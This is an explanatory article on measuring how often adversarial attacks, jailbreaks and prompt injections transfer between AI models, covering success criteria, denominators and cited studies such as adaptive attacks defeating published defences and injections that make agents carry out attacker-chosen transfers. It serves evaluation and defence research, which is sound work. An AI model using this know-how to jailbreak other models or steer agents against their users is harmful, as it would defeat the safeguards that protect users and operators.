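# How to measure whether attacks on one AI model work on others, and whether they still work later

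## What a transfer rate is and which question it answers

In security research, an attack is an input built to make a machine-learning model fail. An attack transfers when it also defeats a model it wasn't built for, and the transfer rate is the share of cases in which this happens. The rate matters mostly because the makers of commercial models keep the inner workings private. An attacker can build attacks on a model that anyone can download and then try them on the private one.

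Researchers met the effect early on in image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into fixed classes. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) made a neural network misclassify images by changing them too slightly for a person to notice. To their surprise, many of the altered images also misled other networks, including some with a different number of layers or trained on different pictures. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), calls such an altered input an adversarial example and its use an evasion attack. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) reports that the share of adversarial examples that also mislead a second model ranges from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the two models, the data and other factors.

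Attacks on language models, the programs behind chatbots, are usually text. Providers train their models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a crime, and a jailbreak is an input that gets a model to fulfil such a request anyway. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page or document so that a model reading it acts against its user or operator. An attacker makes an attack, or first finds that it works, on the source model and then tries it on the target model.

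When an attack makes a model misread an image, the error is easy to spot because the image has a correct label. A chatbot's answer is free text, so a judge, which can be a person, a rule or another model, has to decide whether it counts as a success. The attack success rate is the share of requests for which the judge finds a success. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the rate usually counts requests, not attacks, despite its name. If five wordings of one request all work, they normally count as one success.

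Suppose two companies have trained chatbots A and B not to give away the endings of detective novels. A tester writes 100 requests, each about a different novel, then tries different wordings on A and keeps the best one for each request. A person who has the novels counts an answer as a success if it names the right culprit. A gives away 60 endings. The tester sends the same 100 texts to B, which gives away 30, so the transfer rate from A to B is 30%, counted over all 100 requests. Of those 30 endings, A had also given away 24 and had not given away the other 6. The tester then starts over on B, with the same effort, and gets 80 endings.

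### Three questions

People take a number like that 30% to measure at least three things: how likely an attacker without access to B is to succeed, how vulnerable B is, and how far A and B share a weakness. It fairly measures only the first. B's vulnerability is at least 80%, because a direct attempt succeeded that often. Neither figure measures the shared weakness. For that, we need to see how often A and B gave way on the same novels. B gave way on 24 of the 60 novels where A had given way (40%), and on 6 of the 40 where A had not (15%). If B had given way on 30 novels independently of A, about 18 of them would have been among A's 60. So the two chatbots share some weakness, but not a great deal.

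For image classifiers the separation has an exact form, which Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) derived in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*. Write ℓ for the target's loss, a number that grows as its output gets more wrong. The gradient ∇ℓ points in the direction in which a change to the input raises the loss fastest, and its length ‖∇ℓ‖ gives the steepness. An attacker who cannot see the target follows the source's gradient instead, for a step of length ε. If the step is short enough for the loss to behave like a straight slope, the target's loss rises by

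Δℓ = ε × ‖∇ℓ‖ × cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two models' gradients. The left-hand side is what the outside attacker achieves. The product ε × ‖∇ℓ‖ is what an attacker with full access would achieve, because the target's own gradient makes the angle zero and the cosine 1; it measures the target's vulnerability. The cosine measures how well the two models' weaknesses line up. A poor transfer result can thus come from a sturdy target or from a badly matched source, and the result alone does not reveal which.

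The equation does not apply literally to jailbreaks, because a sentence cannot be changed by a small ε. The three quantities are still distinct, and each needs its own experiment.

To estimate an attacker's chances, the tester makes attacks on the source model, runs them on the target and calculates the share of all of them that succeed. This is close to the definition Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) used in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, which is the proportion of altered inputs made to mislead one model that another model also misclassifies. This rate is an average, but an attacker may care about whether one particular input will work. Katzir and Elovici (2021) argue in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* that an attacker who knows nothing about the target's internals can hardly predict whether a given example will transfer to it. This hardly matters when a failed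 attempt has little consequence, but when it could, say, lock the attacker's account, a 30% rate may overstate the danger.

To learn how vulnerable the target is, the tester has to attack it directly and try hard to succeed. NIST says the main reason to study white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows everything about the system, is to test the system against the worst case. Attacks developed elsewhere give only a lower bound on the target's vulnerability, which can be far below the true level. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Against two of the prompt injection defences, a benchmark's fixed attacks had success rates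 as low as 1%, while an adapted search succeeded more than 95% of the time.

The shared weakness is the hardest of the three to measure, because two fragile models will often fail together whether or not they have anything in common. One published candidate for measuring it is the transfer ratio, which *SoK*, a survey of jailbreaks by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), defines as the success rate on the target divided by the success rate on the source. For the two chatbots it is 30/60, or 0.5. It would still be 0.5 if all 30 of B's failures had been on novels where A didn't fail. The ratio is therefore not evidence of a shared weakness, though it can help an attacker estimate how much effectiveness to expect to lose.

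A transfer rate can also overstate how well an attack transfers. In a table in Szegedy and colleagues' paper, one of their simplest classifiers misread 21.2% of the unaltered training images and 21.1% of the images they had altered to fool a larger network. Because the two error rates are nearly the same, the 21.1% isn't evidence of transfer.

Better measures compare individual inputs. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) ran 33 jailbreak strategies on 313 harmful requests against 20 downloadable models. For each of the 380 ordered pairs of models, they measured how well an input's strength on the source predicts its success on the target. Their score is the probability that an input that succeeds on the target was stronger on the source than an input that fails on the target. Only the order of the inputs' strengths on the source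 matters, so a pair doesn't score high just because attacks often succeed on the target. Pairs of models that represent harmless prompts in similar ways never scored low.

The clearest demonstration that the three quantities differ comes from *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026). The researchers started with 75 models, three for each of 25 collections of training text. The three differed only in the random seed of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The researchers then made two safety-trained versions of each model, using the same examples in a different order, which gave them 150 models. Each answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times, and the researchers recorded how often it failed to refuse each prompt.

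- Shared weakness: two models from the same pretraining run broke on nearly the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.984 after correction for sampling noise. A new pretraining seed on the same text lowered it to 0.811, and different text only a little further, to 0.779.
- Vulnerability: here the text mattered a good deal. It accounted for 49% of the variation in how often models broke, though the uncertainty is wide (12% to 70%).
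- The attacker's chances: the researchers took the tenth of prompts that broke one model most often and tried them on another. A model from a different pretraining run of the same text broke on them 93% as often, and a model trained on different text 92% as often.

An attacker could correctly treat these models as almost interchangeable, while someone studying where their weaknesses come from could correctly conclude that a fair share of them depends on the random seed. The models have only about a billion parameters, and the experiment counted failures to refuse rather than useful harmful answers, so the exact figures may not hold for commercial systems, but the lesson about measurement doesn't depend on those figures.

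### A rate as an estimate of something

Chouldechova and colleagues offer a general way to specify what a rate measures. They start from a clinical trial. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, against 40% on the standard one. The comparison is beyond dispute as a description of those patients. But the claim that the new treatment is better concerns other patients, so it depends on the survival rate in the whole population for which doctors intend the treatment, a rate nobody has observed directly. Statisticians call that rate the estimand, and the observed 65% is an estimate of it.

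An attack success rate is an estimate in the same sense. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, three things fix its estimand. The success criterion, s, states which responses really count as the undesirable behaviour. The distribution of requests, D, states what kinds of harmful task are of interest and in what proportions. The conditions, C, cover what the attacker knows, may do and may spend, including whether the attacker builds the attack on the target or on some other model. With one response per request, the estimand for a transfer attack is

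α = P[ s(L(τ(P)); P) = 1 ], with P drawn from D

P is a plain request, τ is the change, worked out on a source model, that turns P into an attack, and L is the target model. α is the probability that the target's response to the attack fulfils the original request, when that request is drawn at random from D, the distribution of relevant requests. Experiments use a judge in place of the criterion s and a finite list of requests in place of D.

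Two rates are worth comparing only if they pass two tests. The first, which Chouldechova and colleagues call conceptual coherence, is that the quantities being estimated (the estimands) must be comparable. Comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another would fail this test. They found the same problem in a published comparison of jailbreaks, 89% against 31%, where one method had 392 responses per request in which to succeed and the other had one. More data would not have helped, because the two rates estimated different things.

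Each rate must also validly measure its own estimand. It can fail to do so if the judge makes more mistakes on one model's answers than on another's, or if the list includes permitted requests, since answering those is not a failure. One widely cited evaluation reported success rates above 80% for requests about political activities, which OpenAI's rules forbade. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten requests in that category and found that one clearly violated the policy, seven were borderline and two clearly broke no rule.

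Running the same procedure on both models can still give an invalid comparison. If a developer has since trained on the test requests, the same test now measures something else. The procedures also don't always need to be identical. For example, a fair test of one system in English and French has to use different requests in each language.

In practice, D is the weakest part of the scheme. Researchers rarely know what attackers ask for, and most lists of requests are based on what their writers consider harmful. A tester can defend a rate from such a list only as an estimate for requests of that kind.

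Under this framework, one number cannot answer all three questions. The attacker's chances and the target's vulnerability are both probabilities of the form above, but under different conditions C. Shared weakness is a relation between two models' results on the same requests, so a single α cannot express it.

### Conditions to fix before the first run

Some of these conditions change the estimand so much that a tester should write them down before sending anything to the target.

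The attacker may carry over an exact string, a template or a whole method. In the novels example, the string is the complete text about one novel. The template is the same wording with a blank where the title goes. The method is the tester's process of revising the wording, looking at the answer and revising again.

Angell and colleagues carried over strings, sending the same 10,329 inputs to every model. They had not made those inputs on any of the 20, so "source" there means only a model on which an input is known to work. Templates allow a different test, because the attacker can pick the best one on the source and use it for new requests. In the experiment by Chang and colleagues, the best of 91 templates on one model was still the best after a new pretraining seed in only 27% of pairs, against 67% when only the order of the safety training had changed. (The runner-up may be nearly as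 good, so this does not mean that the attack fails in the other 73%.)

When a method is transferred, the attacker uses it to make new attacks against the target itself, as Nasr and colleagues did, so the target is also the source. A high rate shows that the method works on both models, but not whether a single string made on one would work on the other. Papers use the word "transfer" for all of these, and sometimes also for an attack that still works on requests its maker had not used, which need not involve a second model.

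**Whether the attacker may test on the target before choosing an attack.** Papers differ on whether a "black-box" attacker may query the target. Demontis and colleagues use the term for an attacker who cannot query the target at all, and *Defense That Attacks* (2025) likewise allows no queries while the attacker builds the attack. Xu and colleagues use it for an attacker who may send prompts, read the refusals and adapt. Papernot and colleagues got commercial classifiers from Amazon and Google to misclassify 96.19% and 88.94% of inputs, but they first sent each target 800 queries and used the answers to train a local imitation. It would therefore be misleading to read those rates as the success rates of an attacker who cannot query the target.

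*SoK* (2023), a survey of black-box attacks on image classifiers, sorts attackers by how detailed the feedback they receive is, whether they can query interactively, and what other data they hold. Making these assumptions explicit made it possible to strengthen a weak comparison method with help from other models and overturn a published claim of superiority. A tester can also give the attacker access to the target by accident. Trying 91 templates on the target and reporting only the best one amounts to letting the attacker test all 91 there first.

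A transfer rate depends on whether the provider's filters are on. Many commercial systems screen the user's text before it reaches the model, or the answer before it reaches the user. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) reports a 21% success rate for attacks carried from downloadable models to commercial ones, and adds that undisclosed input filtering makes the underlying model hard to evaluate. The 21% figure is suitable for estimating an attacker's chances, since a real attacker meets the filters too. But it is close to useless as evidence that two models share a weakness, because the filters may have stopped attacks that would have worked on the model alone. The tester should name the whole system and date the run, because a provider can patch a filter without changing the model.

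### What a single success proves

One verified success on the target proves that a weakness exists. Chouldechova and colleagues describe much red teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its faults, as a search for this kind of "existence proof", which requires no statistics. One example may be enough for a developer who wants to know what to repair. It can also refute a claim that an attack never transfers.

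A single successful attack doesn't give a rate, because a rate also requires counting the failures. The same success could come from an attack that works half the time or from one that works once in ten thousand tries. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that an example of success doesn't show how consistently the attack works across requests and models, or how much effort it takes. Their results also suggest some caution about crediting the attack for a success. Vicuna-7B, an older downloadable model, fulfilled 12 of their 50 harmful requests when they simply asked. That count comes from the second-strictest of their evaluators for plain requests to that model.

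## Defining success: any failure or one chosen failure

A tester has to define success before counting successes, and for image classifiers there are two usual criteria. Let f(x) be the label the target model gives to an image x, y the true label, and x* the altered image.

Untargeted success: f(x*) ≠ y

Targeted success: f(x*) = y*, where the attacker chose the label y* in advance and y* ≠ y

In both cases x* must stay close enough to x that a person would still see the original picture. An attacker who wants a face-recognition gate to miss a banned visitor needs only an untargeted success, because any wrong name will do. Walking in as the manager takes a targeted success, because the gate must identify the attacker as the manager.

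Every targeted success is also an untargeted success, so the targeted rate can't exceed the untargeted rate on the same altered images. The gap between them depends partly on the number of labels. Most of this research uses ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. A model that picked labels at random would give a wrong one 99.9% of the time and the attacker's chosen one 0.1% of the time. Real classifiers don't guess, so 99.9% is a poor baseline for untargeted attacks, and the attacked model's error rate on unaltered images is a better one. The 0.1% is more useful as a baseline for targeted attacks. If an attack fools the model every time but the wrong label is random, the untargeted rate is 100% and the targeted rate is about 1 in 999.

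### The original comparison

In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016), Liu, Chen and colleagues were the first to study how targeted attacks transfer between large models. They used five ImageNet classifiers (three ResNets, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet) and 100 photographs that all five labelled correctly. For each photograph, they manually chose a target label far in meaning from the true one, such as "sea lion" for a pug. They then altered the photograph to fool one model and tested it on the other four.

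For the targeted attacks, the researchers calculated the matching rate, which is the share of altered images that a model gives the attacker's chosen label. For the untargeted attacks, they reported the second model's accuracy, so a low number in those tables means that the attack worked. Those accuracies mean that the untargeted attacks fooled another model 61% to 95% of the time, with an average of 80% over the 20 pairs of models. The matching rate for the targeted attacks was 100% on the source model, but only 0% to 4% on the others, with an average of 1.6%. Larger changes to the images did not raise the rate on the other models. Even when the researchers accepted the chosen label anywhere among the second model's top five labels, the highest matching rate was 10%.

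That 1.6% is small, but it represents 31 hits in 2,000 trials, and wrong labels picked at random would have produced about two. When the researchers added random noise to the photographs instead, they got no hits.

Their maps of the models' decisions suggest why the two criteria give different success rates. They altered a single photograph in two directions, by varying amounts, and recorded each model's label for every resulting image. The area where the label was correct had much the same outline for all five models, so a change that moved the image out of it for one model usually did so for the others too. Further out, the models disagreed about the label, and no map contained more than 21 of the 1,000 labels. An untargeted attack only has to leave the shared area, while a targeted attack has to reach a particular label, which may be somewhere else on the second model's map or missing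 from it. The maps come from one photograph, so they illustrate this explanation rather than test it, but they are consistent with those rates.

Targeted attacks transferred more often when they were made against several models at once. Liu and colleagues averaged the probabilities that four models gave to the chosen label, altered the image to raise that average, and tested it on a fifth model. The fifth model gave the chosen label 11% to 46% of the time, depending on which model was left out. Untargeted attacks made in the same way fooled the left-out model 94% to 100% of the time. The targeted images also differed more from the originals than before (by about 30 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, against 23), so the number of models may not explain the whole gain, although larger changes alone had not helped earlier.

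The researchers also sent images to Clarifai, a commercial service with its own set of labels. Because they couldn't count exact matches, they judged by eye whether the labels were close to the target, and the success rates depend on that judgment. For example, an image aimed at "stupa", a Buddhist monument, came back with tags including "Buddha" and "temple". Of the targeted images made using four models, 18% got labels close to the target, compared with 2% of those made using VGG-16 alone.

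### Where the wrong labels land

An untargeted attack can succeed by causing a very small mistake. In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021) examined the wrong labels that target models gave. They started with 19,025 photographs that seven classifiers all labelled correctly, and collected 289,244 altered versions that fooled a model other than the source. In 71.1% of cases, the wrong label was already among the top five predictions for the unaltered photograph. When the photograph showed a dog, the wrong label was another kind of dog 84.6% of the time. ImageNet has 130 dog classes, so an arbitrary wrong label would be a dog about 13% of the time.

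For most security questions, confusing two brown dogs should not count as much as misreading a road sign in front of a self-driving car, a comparison that Ozbulak and colleagues make. A tester can group similar classes beforehand and count only errors that cross from one group to another. This criterion falls between untargeted and targeted success.

The same finding affects targeted rates. The true label takes one of the top five places, so the other four labels share 71.1% of the errors, or about 18% each. An attacker who picked one of those four at random as the target would therefore match about 18% of the errors without steering the model towards it. The 0.1% chance level applies only when the target is an arbitrary label. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing distant labels. A targeted rate is hard to interpret unless the paper states how the target labels were chosen.

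### What current image attacks achieve

Even among studies that use the same criterion, published rates are often hard to compare. In *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark called TA-Bench and tested more than 30 untargeted methods under common conditions. Three of the methods average results over many randomly altered copies of each image. A plain attack given the same kind of random alterations and the same number of gradient calculations beat all three. Their improvement probably came from the averaging rather than from the ideas they were named for.

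The rankings also depended on the optimiser, the routine that turns gradients into changes to the image. With a basic optimiser, the targets still labelled 91.58% of the altered images correctly on average, and a method called NAA lowered this to 72.65%, the best result in its group. With a stronger optimiser, the plain attack lowered it to 42.42%, and adding NAA did not lower it further (42.60%). Li and colleagues found a smaller distortion in earlier papers that skipped the resizing and cropping a deployed classifier normally does. In one test, skipping these steps raised the attack's success rate from 12.2% to 13.8%.

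Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, repeated the exercise with more than a hundred methods, untargeted and targeted. Several newer methods did worse than older ones, and the inventors of the newer methods had apparently not made the comparison. Seven of the methods have results under both criteria with ResNet-50 as the source. The table below shows the five that the benchmark classes as input transformations, with results averaged over the seven other ordinary classifiers. Unlike the published averages, these exclude ResNet-50 itself. They also exclude five models with defences.

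| Method | Untargeted success | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|
| OPS | 96% | 24% |
| L2T | 85% | 78% |
| BSR | 84% | 27% |
| DeCoWA | 82% | 26% |
| STM | 79% | 15% |

L2T and BSR are practically equal on the untargeted criterion, yet L2T hits the chosen label almost three times as often. An untargeted rate is therefore a poor guide to the targeted one. (The OPS row needs some caution. Its targeted rates were higher against all five defended models than against any of the seven classifiers averaged here, which is odd.)

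The two columns also come from different attacked images. On one target, L2T's targeted rate was 93.6% and its untargeted rate was 88.0%, which would be impossible if the images were the same. The targeted attacks had 300 steps to improve each image and the untargeted attacks had 10, so the table probably understates how much harder the targeted goal is.

So the 2016 finding that chosen labels rarely carry over no longer holds for the best methods, but it still holds for many others. Wang and colleagues reran Liu and colleagues' method of attacking four models at once, using four convolutional networks as sources and vision transformers, a newer design, as targets. It fooled the transformers 32% to 68% of the time, but produced the chosen label in at most 0.9% of cases. Defences also widen the gap between untargeted and targeted success. Against a model trained on attacked images, L2T's success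 rate was 48.6% untargeted and 0.2% targeted. Much of the 48.6% may be ordinary error, since even very weak attacks scored about 40% on that model.

### From labels to text

A chatbot doesn't choose from a list of 1,000 possible answers, so neither formula applies directly, and papers have defined success in very different ways. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) lists methods ranging from checking the response's opening words for an exact match to having people read the responses, and concludes that success rates from different studies are difficult to compare.

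Most of the criteria fit on a ladder. Take the chatbots trained not to give away the endings of detective novels:

- **No refusal phrase.** The response contains none of a list of phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". "Detective novels are full of surprises" would pass.
- **An answer on the topic.** The response deals with the request, however vaguely. "It was someone close to the victim" would pass.
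- **A specific and usable answer.** The response names the culprit and explains how the crime was done.
- **One prescribed tool call.** The chatbot can operate other software, and it takes exactly the action the attacker specified, for example posting the culprit's name on one particular forum.

If every response that meets a stricter criterion also meets a looser one, the success rate under the stricter criterion can't be higher on the same responses. It is usually much lower, because vague and useless answers are common. Nguyen and colleagues scored eight attacks on three downloadable models in several ways. The attacks succeeded 68.3% of the time on average when judged by the absence of refusal phrases, but only 26.8% when judged by how specific and convincing the answers were.

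The stricter score came from a language model following a published set of instructions called StrongREJECT. The model decides whether the response is a refusal (r = 1) or not (r = 0), and rates its specificity s and its convincingness c from 1 to 5. The score is

z = (1 − r) × (s + c − 2) / 8

and a response counts as a success if z is above 0.5, which requires s and c to add up to at least 7. An answer rated 4 and 3 succeeds, and one rated 3 and 3 fails. Some of the fall from 68.3% to 26.8% may be due to mistakes by the judges rather than to the criterion, a separate problem.

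The drop also differs a lot between attacks. On Qwen3-8B, an attack that rewords the request fell from 100% to 4%, while one that uses persuasion fell from 68% to 36%, so changing the criterion reversed their order. On Vicuna-7B, the persuasion attack rose from 92% to 100%. This can happen because the lowest step of the ladder, which checks for refusal phrases, can reject a response that the other steps accept, such as one that apologises and then gives a full, usable answer.

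A usable answer also needs a definition. *Speak Easy* (2025) proposes attributes that include actionability (clear steps that help someone carry out the harmful act) and informativeness (relevant, meaningful detail). In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out that a model that repeats a harmful text when asked reveals no meaningful new vulnerability. So it seems sensible to require the answer to contain something the attacker did not supply.

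This criterion can understate transfer when the target model is much less capable than the source. If the target complies but writes nonsense, the transfer rate falls, even though its refusal training failed just as badly as the source's. Reporting both the share of responses that were not refusals and the share that were usable lets readers see whether a low transfer rate comes from refusals or from unusable answers.

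### Prescribed tool calls

The last step of the ladder is closest to a targeted attack on a classifier. It mostly comes up in prompt injection against agents, which are models that carry out tasks by calling software tools. *AgentDojo* (2024), a widely used test environment, pairs a user's task with an attacker's task and counts a targeted success if the agent carries out the attacker's task. Program code checks whether it did, as *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes, so no judge has to interpret free text.

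Evaluators can also choose whether a tool call must have the right arguments (details such as the account number for a bank transfer) to count as a success. *Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026) tested a defence that turns untrusted text into a picture before the model reads it. In the paper's own benchmark, any call to the right tool was a success, whatever its arguments. In AgentDojo, the paper used both a strict rule, under which a transfer to the wrong account is a failure, and a relaxed rule, which also counts attempts with wrong or missing arguments as successes. For attacks delivered as text, relaxing the rule left the success rate unchanged for six of the ten models and raised it by at most 5.4 percentage points for the rest.

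The choice of rule mattered more with the defence on. The attack success rate on GPT-5.4 mini was then 7.7% under the strict rule and 12.3% under the relaxed one. A model that obeys the attacker but gets a digit wrong looks safe under the strict rule. This may explain part of the gap, because models copy long numbers less accurately from pictures than from text.

Attack success rates can be high even under a strict criterion. Under the strict rule, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite carried out the attacker's task with at least one of seven attack templates in 90.0% of 130 cases. One likely reason is that the prescribed action is often an ordinary one, such as a bank transfer, which models have no general training to refuse. Another is that the attacker can write down the wanted action and the account number, whereas someone altering a photograph's pixels can't ask for a label so directly. The ladder's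 order holds for criteria applied to the same responses, so if a jailbreak study and a prompt injection study report different rates, the one with the lower rate didn't necessarily use the stricter criterion.

### Why "targeted" is a loose word for text

Many automated jailbreaks search for an input that makes the model begin its response with a fixed phrase such as "Sure, here is". This is a targeted attack in the strict sense, since the attacker chooses one output in advance. But the attacker has no use for the phrase itself, and *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) notes that models often produce it and then refuse. *Jailbreaking as a Reward Misspecification Problem* (2024) found that, among inputs that made the chosen response very likely, its likelihood did not separate successful jailbreaks from failed ones.

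The attacker wants any one of the many responses that would fulfil the request. A jailbreak is therefore targeted in that the request is fixed, but untargeted in that many different texts would fulfil it. Jailbreaks also have no equivalent of the 1-in-1,000 chance level. The closest measure is the baseline rate, which is the share of requests the model fulfils when someone asks plainly.

AgentDojo defines its "untargeted" rate differently, as the share of cases in which the agent fails to complete the user's task correctly and without side effects. The rate therefore includes failures that the attack didn't cause. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5.4 nano completed 56.9% of users' tasks with no attack and 50.3% under attack. Its untargeted rate was therefore roughly 50%, but it failed about 43% of tasks even without an attack. The same model's targeted rate was 14.6%.

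### Matching the criterion to the question

To estimate an attacker's chances, an attack should count as successful only if the attacker gets what they want. A thief needs the money to reach one particular account, so the strict rule, which requires exact arguments, is suitable. Someone seeking harmful instructions needs a usable answer, so counting every response without a refusal phrase as a success would greatly overstate their chances.

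A developer who wants to know how vulnerable a model is should use the loosest criterion that still describes a real fault. For an agent, this is the relaxed rule, because an agent that sends money to a mistyped account has still followed the attacker's instructions. For a classifier, it is any error that would matter in use, which may exclude mistaking one dog breed for another.

A targeted success is stronger evidence of a shared weakness than two unrelated errors, because two classifiers are unlikely to give the same wrong label by coincidence when that label is far from the correct one. For language models, it is often better to count any failure to refuse as a success, even though this criterion is loose, because the quality of an answer also depends on how capable each model is. Chang and colleagues used this criterion in their experiment on identically trained models.

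A tester who saves the responses can score them under several of these criteria with little extra work, as Zhang and colleagues did with their strict and relaxed rules. Naming the main criterion before the run still helps, because a tester who chooses it afterward may be tempted to lead with whichever one gives the most striking rate.

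## Choosing the denominator: requests already answered and attacks that worked on the source

Two testers can agree on what counts as a success, get the same responses from the target, and still publish different transfer rates because they divide by different sets of requests. Most of the disagreement is over whether to include requests that the target answers without any attack and requests for which the attack never worked on the source.

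This example uses the same two chatbots, trained not to give away the endings of detective novels, but with 200 novels. The tester first asks the target plainly for each ending and gets 20, a baseline rate of 10%. The tester then makes one attack per novel on the source, and 120 of them work. The tester sends all 200 attacks to the target, which gives away 60 endings, including all 20 it gave away when asked plainly.

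| | Attack worked on the source | Attack failed on the source | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target answers both plainly and under attack | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Target answers only under attack | 34 | 6 | 40 |
| Target never answers | 72 | 68 | 140 |
| All requests | 120 | 80 | 200 |

At least seven summary figures can come from these counts.

| Figure | Calculation | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60 / 200 | The attacker's chances when sending every attack |
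| 40% | 48 / 120 | The attacker's chances when sending only attacks that worked on the source |
| 15% | 12 / 80 | The chances of an attack that failed on the source |
| 20 points | 30% − 10% | How much the attacks add to the share of requests answered |
| 22% | 40 / 180 | The share of the target's plain refusals that the attacks overcome |
| 32% | 34 / 106 | The same share, using only attacks that worked on the source |
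| 0.5 | 30% / 60% | The rate on the target relative to the rate on the source |

All seven are correct, and a company selling security tests could truthfully advertise the 40% while the target's maker truthfully quoted the 20 points.

The 30% and 40% are the success rates of attackers who behave differently. The first sends all 200 attacks, of which 60 succeed and 140 fail. The second drops the 80 that failed on the source and sends the other 120, of which 48 succeed and 72 fail. Dropping those 80 makes sense if failures hurt the attacker, as when they can get the attacker's account locked. If failures have no consequences, the attacker should send all 200, and 30% is the relevant figure.

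### Attacks that worked on the source

The 40% is a conditional transfer rate. *SEMA* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines one, "Transfer Attack Success Rate", as the share of attack prompts successful against a source model that also succeed against the target. The 2026 jailbreak survey *SoK* measures "cross-model transferability", which divides by all the prompts made on the source, whether or not they worked there. The two definitions would give 40% and 30% on the 200 novels.

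As with the earlier 100 novels, the 40% is evidence of a shared weakness only when compared with the 15%. If the attack had also worked on the target for 40% of the 80 requests where it failed on the source, choosing attacks that worked on the source would have been no better than choosing at random.

When a paper leaves out the second rate, a reader can often work it out. Write *a* for the success rate on the source, *t* for the transfer rate over all requests, *c* for the conditional transfer rate, and *d* for the rate on requests where the attack failed on the source. Every request belongs to one of the two groups, so

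t = a × c + (1 − a) × d

and in the example 0.30 = 0.60 × 0.40 + 0.40 × 0.15. A paper that reports *a*, *t* and *c* for the same requests has therefore also reported *d*, even if it never mentions it.

A conditional rate can also be high because its denominator is small. Suppose an attack works on the source for only 10 of the 200 novels, and works on the target for 9 of those 10 and no others. The conditional rate is 90%, but the attacker gets only 9 endings out of 200, or 4.5%. The attack is weak, and the few requests it worked on may have been the easiest ones.

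Part of the difference between 40% and 15% could arise because some endings are easy to get out of any chatbot by almost any method, rather than because these two share a weakness to the attacks. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) reports something similar within single models. It studies suffixes, which are short nonsensical strings that an attacker adds to the end of a request. Many different suffixes worked on certain requests, including suffixes made for other requests. One way to check for this effect is to use different attacks on the source and the target for the same requests. If attacks on the target still succeed mostly on the requests where attacks on the source did, the requests explain more of the pattern than the attacks do.

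Ball and colleagues also found suffixes that failed on the request they were made for but worked on others. A conditional rate would leave such attacks out if a tester judged them only on their original request. In the example, 12 of the target's 60 successes came from attacks that had failed on the source, and nobody who looked only at the conditional rate would know about them. (The group of attacks that "worked" isn't entirely stable either, since a chatbot may give way on one try and refuse on the next.)

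### The target-to-source ratio

In the same symbols, *SoK*'s transfer ratio, γ, is *t* / *a*. Dividing the equation above by *a* shows how it relates to the conditional rate:

γ = t / a = c + d × (1 − a) / a

For the 200 novels, γ is 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. The added 0.1 comes entirely from requests where the attack failed on the source, so γ is at least as high as the conditional rate and usually higher. It exceeds 1 whenever attacks succeed more often on the target than on the source.

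*SoK* reports an average γ above 1 for three of its 13 attacks (1.32, 1.34 and 2.62). The survey's explanation is that an attack made on a well-defended model may fail there and still get past a weaker one. This is plausible, since Ball and colleagues found a similar asymmetry between two small models, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5. Suffixes made on Llama, which they consider the better aligned of the two, transferred better to Qwen than suffixes made on Qwen did to Llama.

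How the averages were calculated probably matters more, though. The 2.62 belongs to the attack DrAttack, whose average transfer rate was only 11.42%, the tenth highest of the 13. Elsewhere the survey lists DrAttack's success rates on the four source models as 49.5%, 37%, 15.5% and 2.5%. If those were the denominators, a transfer rate of 11.42% would give a γ of about 0.23 for the first source and about 4.6 for the last. An average of such ratios depends mostly on the source model where the attack hardly worked, and the 2.5% rate there represents only five successes in 200 requests.

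Dividing DrAttack's average transfer rate by the average of the four source rates gives 0.44 instead of 2.62. For the other two attacks, the same calculation gives 0.73 instead of 1.34 and 0.52 instead of 1.32. On these figures, none of the three attacks did better on average on the targets than on the sources.

γ is also a bad guide to which attack to worry about. The attack with the highest average transfer rate in the survey, 43.42%, has a γ of only 0.46, partly because it worked more than 95% of the time on three of the four sources. An attack can raise its γ by doing worse on the source, which no attacker would count as an improvement. A paper that uses the ratio to show how much effectiveness an attack loses should give it for each pair of models, with both rates beside it.

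### Requests the target answers plainly

The other disputed group is the 20 endings that the target revealed without any attack. A model trained to refuse harmful requests may answer one anyway because its training is weak or because the request isn't really harmful, and these two cases need different treatment.

Chouldechova and colleagues examined a case of the latter in the evaluation whose political requests they had criticised. It contained 160 supposedly harmful requests, ten for each of 16 forbidden uses. Its baseline rates ranged from 31% for Llama 2 7B Chat to 52% for Vicuna 7B, and reached 80% to 94% in some categories, such as adult content. Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that many were innocuous, so the high rates are weak evidence that the models were unsafe. One request asked how paid subscriptions to adult websites work, and another asked for tips on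 using adult dating apps.

The tester should remove harmless requests for every model, judging each by its content and not by which models answered it. Subtracting a model's baseline answer rate doesn't replace this step, because if the model refuses a harmless question when asked plainly but answers it under attack, subtraction counts that as a gain for the attacker.

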